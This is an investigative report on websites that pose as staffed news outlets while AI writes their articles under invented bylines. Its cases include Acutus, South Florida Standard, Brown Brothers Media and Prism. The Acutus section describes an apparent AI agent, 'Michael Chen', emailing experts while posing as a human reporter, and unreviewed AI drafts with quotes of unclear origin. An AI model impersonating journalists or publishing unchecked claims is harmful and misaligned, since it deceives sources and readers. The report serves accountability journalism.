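# Synthetic Newsrooms with Invented Bylines, and How Search and AI Systems Treat Them as Sources

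## What a synthetic newsroom is and how many have been counted

A synthetic newsroom is a website that presents itself as a staffed news outlet although AI writes most of its articles and its reporters either do not exist or did not write what appears under their names. Some of these sites name no staff. Most exist to earn advertising money, and some spread propaganda. They became cheap to build after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The first survey of them, *Rise of the Newsbots* (Sadeghi and Arvanitis, 2023), appeared within six months and described 49 sites for NewsGuard, a US company that rates the reliability of news outlets. One of them, HistoryFact.in, had taken its "About Us" page from a free online generator without filling in the founder's name or the founding date. Twenty of the 49 listed no contact details. NewsGuard wrote to the other 29; two confirmed that they had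 used AI, and 17 did not reply.

A byline is the line that names an article's author. A masthead is the page or panel that lists an outlet's editors, staff and owner. Both exist to identify the person or company a reader can hold accountable, whether by asking questions, requesting a correction, complaining or suing. An invented byline names a person who does not exist, or a real person who did not write the article.

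Synthetic newsrooms reach readers largely through search engines and news feeds. A search company finds their articles with a web crawler, a program that follows links and copies the pages it reaches. The company stores the copies in an index, the collection from which it draws its search results. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Perplexity can also draw on an index. They answer in their own words and may attach a citation, a link to a web page offered as support for the answer. Software selects the cited page, so a citation does not show that a person has checked it.

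### What it is not

Whether a newsroom is synthetic depends on whether editors control what it publishes and whether the people named on the site exist and answer for it. Many established outlets now use AI to draft or translate, and that alone does not make them synthetic. A fake freelancer sells AI-written stories to a real outlet under a made-up name. This deceives the outlet's editors as well as its readers, but those editors can still retract the piece. A pink slime site looks like independent local news but serves an undisclosed political or commercial interest, and people may write all of it.

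Some outlets fit more than one of these categories because they change over time. Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026), in *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire*, investigated Brown Brothers Media, a company that bought legitimate news sites and filled them with AI-written articles. The Global Investigative Journalism Network's *The Rise of AI-Generated ‘News’ and Fake Journalists* puts the number of author personas at more than 50. When the reporters asked for comment, the company deleted dozens of author profiles, and it later admitted that the bylines "did not identify real people". It then kept publishing AI-generated stories, some signed "editorial team" and others published under real people's names at a pace no real author could match. By the definition above, these sites are now synthetic newsrooms.

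Jean-Marc Manach, an investigative journalist at the French news site Next, described a harder case in an interview with Jordaan (2026), *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*. One of France's three main internet media groups has real employees, he said, but half of the journalists on some of its websites did not exist. A company like that has to be judged site by site.

### Pink slime before and after language models

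The nickname "pink slime" comes from a cheap beef filler. Invented bylines in local news are older than chatbots. In 2012 the public radio programme This American Life reported that Journatic, an American company that supplied local stories to newspapers, had run some of them under false names. Brian Timpone, one of Journatic's founders, later built the network of local sites that includes Metric Media.

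*Phony 'news' portals surpass US newspaper sites* (AFP, 2024) reports NewsGuard's count of these operations and notes that they needed large numbers of writers. By June 2024, NewsGuard had found at least 1,265 pink slime sites in the United States. Of these, 167 were Russian disinformation sites that NewsGuard linked to John Mark Dougan, a former US law enforcement officer who fled to Moscow. NewsGuard attributed the others to conservative and left-leaning backers, including Metric Media, Courier Newsroom and States Newsroom. The news site Axios found that nearly half of the sites targeted swing states.

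NewsGuard compared the 1,265 sites with Northwestern University's count of 1,213 local newspaper websites and concluded that a site claiming to cover local news was more likely than not to be fake. The comparison doesn't support that conclusion, because the 1,213 leaves out local digital sites, public radio newsrooms and ethnic publications, which Northwestern also looks for when deciding whether an area is a "news desert". It also doesn't show how likely a reader is to land on a fake site, since it counts a widely read newspaper and a site with no readers equally.

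Pink slime and AI-written sites now overlap, so adding their totals would count some sites twice. By March 2026 NewsGuard had linked 358 AI-written sites to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian influence operation whose sites imitate local newspapers in the United States and Europe. New cases have also come from domestic politics. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reported for the US public radio network NPR on ten sites that each promote one Democrat in a competitive House race. One of them, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about the same candidate in Michigan. The ten belong to a group of 37 sites that the security firm VisionHeight identified, and NPR could not establish who runs them.

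### NewsGuard's criteria and counts

NewsGuard keeps a separate tally of AI-written sites. It first called them "Unreliable AI-Generated News" sites and now calls them AI content farms. NewsGuard (2023) set out four criteria, and a site must meet all of them:

1. There is clear evidence that AI produces a substantial portion of the content.
2. There is strong evidence that the site publishes this content without significant human oversight.
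3. An average reader could assume from the presentation that human writers or journalists produced the content.
4. The site does not clearly disclose that AI produces it.

The second criterion excludes real outlets that use AI under editors' supervision. None of the four criteria concerns staff, so a site that signs everything "Admin" counts the same as one with a page of invented reporters. The total therefore doesn't measure how common invented bylines are.

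NewsGuard keeps a running total on a tracker page and overwrites the figure with each update, so some older totals have to be dated from other people's copies. The Guardian Nigeria recorded the count for 22 February 2024. beSpacific's *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation* gives a later count, and The Decoder's *NewsGuard identifies nearly 1,000 unreliable AI bot websites in 16 languages* gives the next. Both must predate the total for 11 November 2024 in O'Connor's *Watch Out* (2024). The March 2026 figure comes from a NewsGuard press release (2026), and the latest comes from the tracker itself, *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, which Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues last updated on 23 June 2026.

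| Date | AI content farms found so far | Average new sites a month since the last firmly dated count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May 2023 | 49 | |
| 19 May 2023 | 125 | 76 in 18 days |
| 22 February 2024 | 713 | about 64 |
| between February and November 2024 | 794 | |
| between February and November 2024 | 966 | |
| 11 November 2024 | 1,121 | about 47 |
| May 2025 | nearly 1,300 | about 30 |
| between May 2025 and March 2026 | 2,089 | |
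| 12 March 2026 | 3,006 | about 170 |
| 23 June 2026 | 3,749 | about 220 |

The average number of new sites NewsGuard found each month fell until the spring of 2025, then rose more than fivefold. NewsGuard also changed how it searches during the same period.

In 2023 the analysts searched Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and a media monitoring service for chatbot error messages containing phrases such as "as an AI language model". They then ran articles from the sites they found through GPTZero, an AI-text detector. All 49 of the first sites had published at least one such message. CountyLocalNews.com had printed one as a headline that began "Death News", followed by the chatbot's apology for refusing the request. The method missed operators who deleted these messages or used a model that produced fewer of them, which may partly explain why the count grew more slowly through 2024.

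The system announced in the March 2026 release instead uses software from Pangram Labs, a company that makes AI-text detectors, to find sites where a substantial share of the content appears to be machine-written. NewsGuard's analysts then remove false positives. According to Trend Hunter's *NewsGuard Partners With Pangram to Launch AI Content Farm Tool* (2026), an item that AI helped to write, the partners had tested the system for more than six months before the launch. If that is right, the software was in use by the autumn of 2025, during the steepest part of the rise. NewsGuard interprets its figures as accelerating pollution of the web. Some of the increase must be real, but some probably consists of sites that the old phrase searches would have missed, and the published totals give no way to separate the two. Running the new software on archived pages from 2023 and 2024 would help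 considerably in telling them apart.

The test may also have loosened. The March release lists three criteria and omits the one about human oversight, though the tracker still listed all four in June. Under the old method, a stray error message was good evidence that nobody had read the page. A detector's score indicates how a text was written, but it cannot show whether an editor reviewed it afterwards. If the analysts no longer look for separate evidence of whether an editor did, the newer entries have passed an easier test than the older ones.

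NewsGuard also said in March that the total was growing by 300 to 500 sites a month. Over about the next three months it grew by 743, or roughly 220 a month, which is well below that range but far above the pace of 2024.

### What the count leaves out

The gap is clearest in France, where Manach has kept a list since early 2024, when Google Alerts began sending him to news sites whose journalists turned out not to exist. He had about 75 sites by May 2024, more than 500 by December and 1,000 early in 2025. Press Gazette's *French journalist who uncovered 4000 fake AI news websites* puts the count at 4,000 by the middle of that year. By July 2026 he had listed 15,000 sites in French and about 1,500 in English. In November 2026, *IA et faux médias* (Truong, 2026), an article that Wikimédia France wrote jointly with Next, put the French total at nearly 20,000. That is more than five times the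 number NewsGuard had listed across 16 languages.

Manach uses no AI-text detectors because he thinks they make too many mistakes in both directions. He checks how many articles an author publishes and at what hours, whether the author exists, which company the legal notice names, and which other sites share an owner in the public register of web addresses or use the same advertising account. Better detection software therefore cannot explain the growth of his list, and this is the best evidence that the rise in NewsGuard's numbers is partly real. However, reports from readers have also helped his list grow. Users of Next's free browser extension, which warns them about the sites, have sent in more than 5,000. Fewer than 300 publishers launched over three quarters of the sites, Manach told Jordaan, and a few of them run more than 10,000 sites each, built largely to link to one another and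 raise search rankings. An ownership search that identifies one of these publishers could add thousands of sites to the list in a month when no new ones went online.

Definitions account for some of the gap between the two lists. GESTE's *Un quart des Français consultent des sites générés par l’IA* (2025), a press release from a French association of online publishers that runs an audience survey with Next, covers sites whose content AI writes "in whole or in part". That is wider than NewsGuard's first criterion. Next's browser extension, however, warns only about sites that look mostly AI-generated. In the only outside check, Wikipedia volunteers examined a little over 800 sites on Next's list, all of which the encyclopedia had cited as sources, and found no false positives. The sample was not random, and sites that somebody thought worth citing may differ from most sites in a link farm.

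NewsGuard's fourth criterion, which concerns clear disclosure, could also keep some sites off its list. *« Sites d'actu » générés par IA*, an article from the French media-criticism association Acrimed, quotes a local news site's legal notice, which states that a computer program writes the articles and that they go online without human review. Under a strict reading of the criterion, this notice could count as clear disclosure and exclude the site, although few people who open a local story will read the notice. Outsiders cannot easily see how NewsGuard decides such cases, because it provides the full list only on request and licenses the data to advertisers and technology companies.

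Neither total is a good measure of readership. Médiamétrie, the French audience-measurement company, followed the 250 most visited sites in Next's category. Truong reports that the share of the French population that visited at least one of them in a month rose from 25 percent in October 2025 to almost 40 percent in April 2026. Those 250 are under two percent of the sites Manach had listed by July.

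## How the articles and the staff are produced

Outsiders can usually see only what a synthetic newsroom publishes, and have to guess how much human work goes into it. The Wire by Acutus, a site about American politics and business that went online on 29 December 2025, is an exception because its operators left parts of their editing software and internal records publicly accessible. *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, published in Model Republic on 24 April 2026, uses this material to reconstruct how the site worked. Johnston, who wrote the article, heads the Midas Project, a nonprofit that investigates AI companies and publishes Model Republic.

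By then Acutus had published 94 full-length articles, nearly one a day, on subjects including AI policy, Senate races, pharmacy reform, nuclear energy and franchising. Its operators called it "expert-sourced journalism", mentioned an "editorial team" and invited visitors to apply as contributors, but the site had no masthead, bylines or information about its owner.

Johnston ran all 94 articles through Pangram, the AI-text detector that NewsGuard now also uses. It classified 69 percent as fully AI-generated, 28 percent as partly AI-generated and only three articles as human work. Pangram's developer claims a false-positive rate close to zero, and even a rate of one in a hundred would mean that only about one of the articles was wrongly flagged. The "partly" category is harder to interpret, because it could include articles that a person drafted and a chatbot then polished.

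### From a topic form to a published story

Acutus is a web application, so a visitor's browser downloads a program that displays the pages. The download also contained parts of the dashboard the operators used to make their stories. Johnston calls his account of the process a "best guess" because he worked from labels and fields in this code and did not see the dashboard in use.

The operator starts by filling in a form to create a "topic". One field is for background on the subject, which the AI uses for both its interview questions and the article. Another is for questions that an "AI interviewer" might ask. A person can therefore choose the subject and set the angle before the software writes anything. A "Generate Story Draft" button turns the topic into an article, and a "Regenerate" button repeats the step. Other tools extract quotes from research notes and check grammar. The AI interviewer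 appears to send written questions to outside experts, and the dashboard has a place to review their answers.

The draft then goes through an automated review. The evidence for this step is firmer, because the web address that supplied the homepage with articles also returned each one's internal production record. The software scored articles out of 100 for quote accuracy, source verification, compliance with Associated Press style and a fourth category labelled only "acutus". It also gave each article a fact-checking status. In every category except "acutus", it flagged issues and proposed corrections, and the record shows when someone, presumably the operator, resolved each issue. Some entries preserve the earlier wording in a field named "aiOriginalText". Johnston argues that this name makes sense only if AI wrote the original drafts.

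The operator took a median of 44 seconds from resolving the first issue to resolving the last, then pressed the publish button a median of 10 seconds later. Someone may have studied the draft before the first issue was resolved, since the 44 seconds do not include that time. But 10 seconds is only long enough to read perhaps forty words, so in a typical case nobody can have read the whole article after the last correction.

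Of the 94 stories, 42 were published with an overall status of "needs_revision" from the automated reviewer. Johnston takes this as a sign that the AI system had rated them not ready to publish. The software may instead have failed to update the status after the operator accepted the corrections, in which case some of the 42 had no outstanding problems. Either way, the status did not prevent publication. Records like these are much better evidence of missing human oversight, NewsGuard's second criterion, than a detector's score.

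### Interviews by "Michael Chen"

Johnston's investigation began with an email that Nathan Calvin, vice president and general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, received in mid-April 2026. A "Michael Chen" of Acutus was requesting comment for a story about an AI bill in Tennessee. The email came from a generic "reporter" address, already gave the article's full title, framed the subject in loaded terms and offered only a written Q&A. Web and social media searches found no Michael Chen publicly connected to Acutus, and Pangram classified the email as fully AI-generated. PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* describes another message, in which Chen asked the campaign group to respond to an article about "escalating anti-AI radicalism".

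Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* refers to "fake bylines", but Acutus printed no bylines, and Chen's name is known only from emails. Readers of the articles therefore had no author's name to look up. Calvin's suspicion of the name in the emails led to the site's exposure.

Johnston concludes that Chen "appears to be the AI agent", meaning a program that carries out tasks such as sending email on its own. The code has fields for an "AI interviewer" and a "reporter agent", and a default message that interviews submitted by the agent will appear there for review. This is good evidence that the developers built the site to work with such an agent, but it does not prove that the agent wrote to Calvin, because a person could have asked a chatbot to draft the email and signed it with a made-up name. The difference matters little to anyone who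 replied, since the reporter did not exist in either case.

At least one expert, Harvard Business School professor Joseph Fuller, did reply. In a LinkedIn post, he called Acutus the work of several "independent journalists" and said he was glad to have given it his views. The post included a link to the Acutus article that quoted him, which was about hiring people for their skills. Acutus had published the article eight days before a bill on skills-based federal contracting headed to the House floor. Fuller's post does not establish whether a person or a program contacted him, but it shows that he thought human reporters produced the site. His quote also gave the article something readers could verify, because a real professor had said it.

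Many of the other quotes appear to come from text already on the web, which is consistent with the dashboard's tool for extracting quotes from research notes. Some articles quote unnamed Republican Senate staffers, operatives or strategists, in several cases described as "close to Senate leadership", whose remarks support whichever interest the article favours. Johnston suspects that someone fed these quotes into the system. A language model could also have made them up, and nothing in the public record shows which happened.

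An interviewing program also makes it easy to put pressure on people. One Acutus article attacked John Sherman, an AI-safety advocate and longtime broadcast journalist, for suggesting on his podcast that people would burn down data centres if they understood the risks of AI. The article named every client listed by Sherman's video production and consulting firm, which is unrelated to the podcast. It said Acutus had contacted each one to ask whether it intended to keep working with him. None agreed to comment, but the article said one had "privately indicated" it no longer did.

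Human reporters can behave this way too, but Acutus named no editor to whom a client could have complained about the publication of a private remark. A commenter on Johnston's article claimed to have pointed out factual errors in an Acutus piece about PauseAI and to have received no correction.

### Crawlers and readers

Acutus offered its stories as a wire service. It put them in a feed under a Creative Commons licence, so that any publisher could reuse them. Johnston also found signs that the developers wanted AI systems to take in the site:

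- The robots.txt file, which sets out what crawlers may copy, gave liberal permissions to specific AI crawlers.
- The site had an ai-plugin.json file, part of a discontinued method for connecting websites to ChatGPT.
- It also had an llms.txt file, an experimental format for describing a site to language models. This one presented Acutus as "independent journalism" and promised a "strict zero-hallucination editorial standard".

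"Hallucination" usually refers to a language model's fabrications, so the promise is an odd one for a newsroom of human reporters to make. The files are evidence of what the developers wanted, but they do not show whether any assistant ever used an Acutus story or whether an llms.txt file makes that more likely.

Few people seem to have read the site. Johnston's Google searches returned almost nothing about it except the site itself, and he found only four posts on X that linked to it. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* reported in August 2026 that Acutus was still online but had published nothing new since it was exposed. The article called the site a "dismal failure" with almost no traffic, and argued that a more convincing version would need more human work, with diminishing returns.

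That is a fair judgment of its readership. Plagiarism Today also says the deception was obvious to just about everyone, which is hard to reconcile with Fuller's post or with the nearly four months the site ran before Johnston exposed it. Johnston also got much of his evidence because the operators carelessly left code and records open. Without those, he would have had only a detector's scores, an odd email and a reporter he could not find.

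### The dispute over funding

Johnston's headline adds that "OpenAI's super PAC appears to be funding" the site. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, provided it does not coordinate with candidates. This one, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 to oppose state regulation of AI and support candidates friendly to the industry. Johnston infers the funding from a chain of business and political connections; he found no record of a payment from the super PAC in the code.

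Patrick Hynes, president of the Republican public relations firm Novus Public Affairs, had written or reshared two of the four X posts that linked to Acutus. He is based in New Hampshire, and a surprisingly large share of the site's articles concerned New Hampshire and Maine. One article quoted him, speaking for Novus, praising the New Hampshire governor's deregulatory housing policy. The New Hampshire Home Builders Association, a Novus client, favoured the same approach.

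In January 2026 Acutus also attacked pharmacy benefit managers, the companies that administer drug coverage for insurers, ten days before President Trump signed a law to reform them. PhRMA, the drug manufacturers' trade group and another Novus client, had lobbied for the reform. The article quoted nobody from PhRMA, but its internal source log listed "PhRMA statements". This is some of the stronger evidence because it comes from Acutus's own records, although anyone writing against pharmacy benefit managers might have consulted PhRMA's public statements.

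Novus's client list includes Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm whose chief executive, Zac Moffatt, co-founded the super PAC Leading the Future. The super PAC's main donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. About 15 percent of Acutus's articles covered AI, and they made arguments that Leading the Future also makes. They criticised states that regulate AI, cast doubt on OpenAI's rival Anthropic, and blamed the rhetoric of journalists and activists for violence against OpenAI.

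The evidence weakens with each link in the chain. It is reasonable to suspect that Novus was involved in Acutus, but a client list shows only that Targeted Victory hired Novus, not what for. Johnston also judged that more than a third of the articles read like paid advocacy, for interests including drug makers, cryptocurrency, cinemas, natural gas and several Republican Senate campaigns. That mixture looks more like the work of a public relations firm with many clients than a site built for one super PAC. Landymore called the OpenAI links circumstantial in *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists*. Johnston is not neutral. He says that the same political network had used an anonymous X account to target him. But his findings about the code do not depend on his neutrality, since anyone could open the same files when he published.

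Leading the Future replied on X, in a statement that Obsolete reproduces, that it had not known of Acutus before the article and did not use it. The super PAC said that a "third-party vendor" had apparently used it without its knowledge, and that it had ended that vendor's engagement. This is an important concession, but the super PAC did not name Novus or any other firm, identify any articles or explain who paid for them. Johnston's article contains no comment from Novus or Hynes, and his suggestion that Novus ran the site remains an inference.

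Some retellings go further than the evidence. PauseAI writes that the "trail of ownership" appears to lead back to OpenAI, but Johnston's argument was about funding, and he traced no ownership. Obsolete writes that Johnston caught Build American AI, the super PAC's sister nonprofit, paying the contractor, but his April article mentions the group only as an example of earlier astroturfing (passing off a paid campaign as a grassroots one).

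OpenAI did not answer Landymore's questions about Acutus before his article appeared. Its later statements concern the super PAC. In May a spokesperson told WIRED that the company had no corporate affiliation with Leading the Future or Build American AI and had given them no funding or other support. In a 1 June post, OpenAI described Brockman's involvement as personal, denied that the company directed the super PAC or had "visibility into their operations", and condemned astroturfing by groups that lobby on AI.

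Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* quotes a text message of 3 May in which Nathan Leamer, Build American AI's director, wrote that four entities funded his project and that OpenAI was "just one of them". Leamer later added that the corporate funders "all have a say", though they dealt with Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, who run Leading the Future. The super PAC's spokesman responded that neither it nor any affiliate had ever received money from OpenAI, and that Moffatt and Vlasto alone made its decisions. OpenAI said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI.

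Both accounts of the money could be accurate if Leamer used "OpenAI" as shorthand for its president, Greg Brockman. He and his wife Anna gave $25 million to Leading the Future, which, by Leamer's account, funds Build American AI. The claim that funders have a say is harder to reconcile with the super PAC's denial. The law does not require the nonprofit to disclose its donors, so outsiders cannot check who they are. Leamer's messages concern Build American AI and are not evidence that OpenAI paid for Acutus or knew about it.

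Within days of OpenAI's June post, Build American AI admitted that an outside vendor was behind several anonymous X accounts that Johnston and the journalist Taylor Lorenz had exposed. This was the second time in about six weeks that Leading the Future or its sister group had attributed a covert campaign to a contractor. Plagiarism Today says such denials may be true, but notes that they are easy to issue because layers of firms separate the donors from the people who do the work.

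Stan (2026) reported on 1 October, in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, that Brockman had told OpenAI staff he had no plans to give the super PAC the second $25 million. The Brockmans had originally promised $50 million in total, according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026), which links his change of course to a backlash against the group.

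## Who runs these sites and what they gain

Acutus looks like paid advocacy, in which someone with an interest in a law or an election pays for favourable stories. Other operators want advertising money, better search results for a person's name, or influence on behalf of a government. The number of readers a site needs depends on its aim. A publisher who relies on advertising needs millions of page views, while someone trying to push an old news report off the first page of Google may need no readers. The purpose of at least one site, The Editorial, is unknown.

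### Search reputation: the South Florida Standard

In the first months of 2026, a local news site called the South Florida Standard published three stories a day, including weekends, and four on Easter Sunday. Payne (2026), in *The rise and fall of an AI-driven ‘local news outlet’*, reported for the Florida Trib that AI had created the site's editor-in-chief, Sofia Delgado, and her colleagues, including their headshots and biographies. Delgado's biography described her as a bilingual mother of two, born and raised in Hialeah. Most of the invented staff had almost no online presence beyond a few social media profiles, which dated from early 2026 and had no posts or followers. Much of the site's copy appears to be an AI rewrite of stories from Florida Politics, a site run by the publisher Peter Schorsch. The Standard's administrators said they had not intended to plagiarise.

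The investigation, which the public radio station WLRN republished, explains how Payne found the owner. Casey Frechette, who teaches journalism at the University of South Florida and has worked on websites for twenty years, examined the site's source code and found the same code behind the Charleston Sentinel in South Carolina and the San Francisco Download in California. He was "99% confident" that one operator managed all three. The code also contained links to The Discoverability Company, a Philadelphia firm that manages its clients' online reputations. Its founder, Drew Chapin, later acknowledged responsibility for the Standard.

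Chapin is a former startup chief executive who pleaded guilty in 2021 to defrauding investors. He now helps other people with embarrassing search results, and says this lets them find housing and jobs. He usually cannot remove the old pages about a client, so he adds new ones. The first page of search results has room for only a few links, so each new page that ranks well for a client's name leaves less space for a report of the client's conviction. He told a support group for business executives dealing with prison and its aftermath to "bury it" and "take control of the narrative."

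At least nine of the "reporters" on the three sites shared their names with people accused or convicted of fraud or conspiracy. One who covered cars had the same name as someone convicted of selling Ferraris that did not exist. At some points in 2023, every reporter on the San Francisco Download's homepage had such a name, and one shared the name of the operator, Drew Chapin. The administrators said that AI had generated all the names at random and that any matches were coincidences. Chance cannot plausibly explain why every name on the homepage matched, especially when one was the operator's.

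Chapin's trade suggests a better explanation. Anyone who searched for one of these names might find a journalist's articles and staff biography among the reports of a fraud case. Some of the "reporters" also had personal websites that listed their jobs at Chapin's outlets and carried markers linking the sites to his firm. If this was the plan, the articles existed to display the bylines. This remains an inference, because Chapin would neither confirm nor deny that he worked for any particular person, and Payne did not establish that the people with these names had paid for the pages or knew about them.

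The operators gave two other accounts of the Standard's purpose. In an email, the unnamed administrators said they were building "search engine authority" to sell the site to a domain investor, someone who trades in web addresses. Domain authority, as the search industry calls it, comes from an address's age, past content and links from other sites, and a buyer can use it to help new pages rank. Chapin later called the site a six-month experiment, partly to help him understand why his clients' unwanted search results were so persistent. Archived pages show that at least one of his sites had been running since 2023. The accounts are compatible, since a site that ranks well could promote a client's name and then be sold.

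Chapin showed a reporter how little such a site costs. He used a $10 domain name and gave an AI assistant a brief prompt, and in 15 minutes it produced a local news site with a mission statement, a masthead, invented reporters with email addresses, and a batch of articles. He said he had set up 17 sites in all, including a Hawaii-based medical journal, and that together they had more than 3,500 URLs and had drawn more than 44,000 visitors.

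That is about 12.6 visitors for each URL, or 2,600 for each site. Both totals come from Chapin, who did not disclose a full list of the sites and may have counted bots as well as people. Even if every visitor had been a person and had brought in one cent of advertising revenue, the 17 sites would have earned about $440 in total. The domain names alone would have cost $170 at his price.

Chapin said the experiment didn't work very well, because search engines can tell The New York Times from a fake outlet and his sites weren't breaking through. The visitor numbers support this, but the sites may still have worked as reputation management. A story about the Florida budget competes with every newsroom in the state, while a page about someone with an uncommon name may compete with only a few others. Chapin gave no search rankings for the names on his mastheads, and he had just been exposed, which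 gave him a reason to play down any success. Anyone who saved the search results for those nine names before he took the sites offline could check whether the old news stories moved up afterwards.

### Advertising: Brown Brothers Media

While Chapin built new sites for almost nothing, Brown Brothers Media bought old ones that already had readers and a standing with Google. The brothers Justin, Lachlan and Brendan Brown run the Singapore-based company, which dates from 2020. According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Here's Every Known Publication Owned by Brown Brothers Media*, it started with a few brands, including Ideapod, Hack Spirit and others the brothers had founded. AV Club's *Read This*, a summary of Futurism's investigation, adds that the brothers came from Australia and set up in Vietnam because living and labour were cheap there. They hired gig workers in Vietnam, the Philippines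 and elsewhere in Southeast Asia to produce articles. Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026) reported in *You Know Those Three Brothers Who Buy Struggling News Sites* that the company fired virtually all its writers after the release of ChatGPT.

Brown Brothers Media's purchases included DMNews, the vegan lifestyle magazine VegOut and Space Daily, a space news site more than 30 years old. In November 2025 the company announced a "six-figure" deal for Silicon Canals, an 11-year-old Dutch site about European startups, and promised that the site would keep its editor-in-chief and editorial focus (Brown Brothers Media, 2025). Brown wrote in *Expanding Our Network*, "We do not buy sites to strip them for parts." But VegOut's founder, Maggie Ortlieb, said the new owners had turned her magazine into "just another AI-written content website".

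Harrison Dupré and Christian counted many thousands of AI-generated articles a month across the network. Justin Brown said the company had more than 25 staff, including designers and developers. Its guidelines promise that human editors review, fact-check and approve everything before publication. At 5,000 articles a month, a cautious reading of "many thousands", 25 people would each have to check nearly ten articles every working day, even if they did nothing else. The promise is hard to believe, though freelance editors could have done some of the checking.

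In May 2025, Brown Brothers Media (2025) claimed more than 50 million page views a month and credited the traffic to Google search and Google Discover, a feed of articles that Google selects for each user. Harrison Dupré and Christian reviewed outside data that put the network at around 64 million visits a month. Brown Brothers Media's *2025 Year in Review* claims more than 200 million readers for the year, including more than 100 million at VegOut. These figures can't be used to confirm one another, because one reader can make several visits and open several pages on each. AV Club reports that the network had more monthly page views than NPR and nearly as many as The Washington Post.

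Brown Brothers Media's *Editorial Guidelines* (2026) say that most of the company's revenue comes from display advertising. They give no amount, but a rough calculation shows why buying an established site could be profitable. *A Highly Trafficked Space News Site Invented a Fake NASA Engineer* (Tangermann, 2026) reports an estimated ten million page views a month for Space Daily. At an assumed rate of two dollars per thousand page views, a site of that size would take in $20,000 a month. It would recover a purchase price of $100,000, the smallest six-figure sum, in five months, before other costs. At the same rate, the whole network would take in $100,000 a month from its claimed 50 million page views.

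### The company's reply

Before Futurism published its investigation, Justin Brown wrote in *Investing in Editorial Quality Across Our Network*, "Our writers are real people with real expertise in their subject areas." He also wrote that the company had added structured data, labels in a page's code that software can read, to help search engines identify its authors. Futurism found that one Space Daily author, "Dr. Katherine Chen", supposedly a former engineer at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, was invented.

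The company later admitted that its bylines and some of the authors' credentials were false. "That was wrong," it said of its practice before May 2026. It said it had stopped using those bylines in May and begun removing or correcting the older articles. The admission contradicts Brown's assurance, although it came from the company and not from Brown by name.

An archived copy of Chen's profile dates from April 2026, which fits the company's account of the timing. However, Tangermann writes that the mass deletions began after Futurism started investigating, so the company's own review may not have been the only reason for them.

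The company's new rules also conflict on pen names. The May 2026 guidelines say that pen names represent real team members or freelancers. In a post for Brown Brothers Media, Justin Brown allows a pen name to be "an editorial device" for personal essays if the byline page says so. A first-person essay under such a name might not describe any real person's life. The post also says that most daily articles now carry the byline of a publication's editorial team. This removes the false names, but readers can't tell from the byline whether any editor worked on a particular article.

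*That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) reported on 30 September that the company had stopped publishing, at least for the time being. Google had offered only a generic comment before the investigation appeared and seemed to take no lasting action. About two weeks after the investigation appeared, the company's sites had vanished from Google News and did not come up even in a search for their exact names, according to the Greek news site Madata.GR in *Σκάνδαλο στην αμερικανική δημοσιογραφία με εταιρεία που αγόραζε site* (2026). Most of the company's traffic seemed to come from Google, and without it the titles the company had bought would have lost most of their value, though the bad publicity alone could have led it to stop.

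### Rewriting local reporting: Prism in Michigan

Prism News also wants advertising money, but it builds its sites from scratch and relies on other newsrooms to do the reporting. Interlochen Public Radio's *Michigan’s newest newsrooms are AI machines built on others’ reporting* (2026) examined Prism's site for Grand Traverse County, one of more than 200 that the company runs across the United States. Some of the others cover hobbies such as sourdough baking and bonsai. Prism is an Israel-based startup with four employees, according to LinkedIn. In its launch material of May 2026, the company said it planned to create hundreds of sites, automate production and sell advertising at scale.

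The Grand Traverse site publishes two to six local stories a day under the names of nearly 40 reporters, none of whom exist. Having so many invented reporters could also help Prism avoid detection. If it divides the stories evenly, each name appears only once every one to three weeks. Manach's check on how many articles an author publishes works well against names that appear on dozens of articles a day, but it would not flag these.

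Jonah Ezell, a young chicken farmer, appeared in one of the stories, but Prism never contacted him. The company summarised a report by the local outlet UpNorthLive, reused photographs of his farm and added an AI illustration of him on a hill above his chickens. Ezell said the picture "almost passes", but the structures in it were not his and could make people think he farmed on a much larger scale. Worse, some illustrations showed people as a different race, and one showed sheriff's deputies carrying out a flood rescue that never happened. The text also contained errors. One article put Traverse City in the wrong part of Michigan, and another gave the wrong reason for a petition to recall the county prosecutor.

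Prism says it was built for communities that have lost their local news, and its launch material cites 213 US counties with no local source. A site that rewrites other outlets' stories can do little for those counties, because they have the fewest stories to rewrite. It can do more damage where a newsroom still exists. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told Interlochen that such sites take clicks and advertising money from the outlets that pay reporters to attend meetings and call sources. That is plausible, but the station's article gives no traffic or revenue figures for Prism, so the size of the loss is unknown.

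Prism is more open than the South Florida Standard. It admits on its AI disclosure page that nobody edits individual articles by hand before publication and that the system can get names and dates wrong. That disclosure might keep Prism off NewsGuard's list of AI content farms under a strict reading of the criteria. The company's co-founder, Daniel Koren, turned down repeated interview requests and did not answer written questions in time for the story. Interlochen, the radio station investigating Prism, later sent it corrections to several articles. Prism has since published them, so someone at the company responds to at least some complaints.

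### State influence: Dougan's network and its successors

A government can run these sites without making money from them. The 167 American sites that NewsGuard linked to John Mark Dougan in 2024 posed as local news outlets. This format suits government propaganda because readers are less suspicious of a false claim from what looks like a small American paper than of the same claim from a Russian address, and few people outside a town know which papers it has.

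The closest later figure is the 358 sites that NewsGuard had linked to the Storm-1516 operation by March 2026. That is more than double the earlier 167, but the difference doesn't measure growth, because the 167 were all American sites and Storm-1516 also imitates European papers. The totals don't show how many of Dougan's original sites are still running, but they do show that exposing this kind of network in 2024 did not end it.

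At the price Chapin paid, 358 domain names cost less than $3,600, so money would hardly have been an obstacle. Earlier pink slime sites often used algorithms or cheap labour to rewrite other outlets' stories, according to Interlochen Public Radio, and AI greatly speeds up that work.

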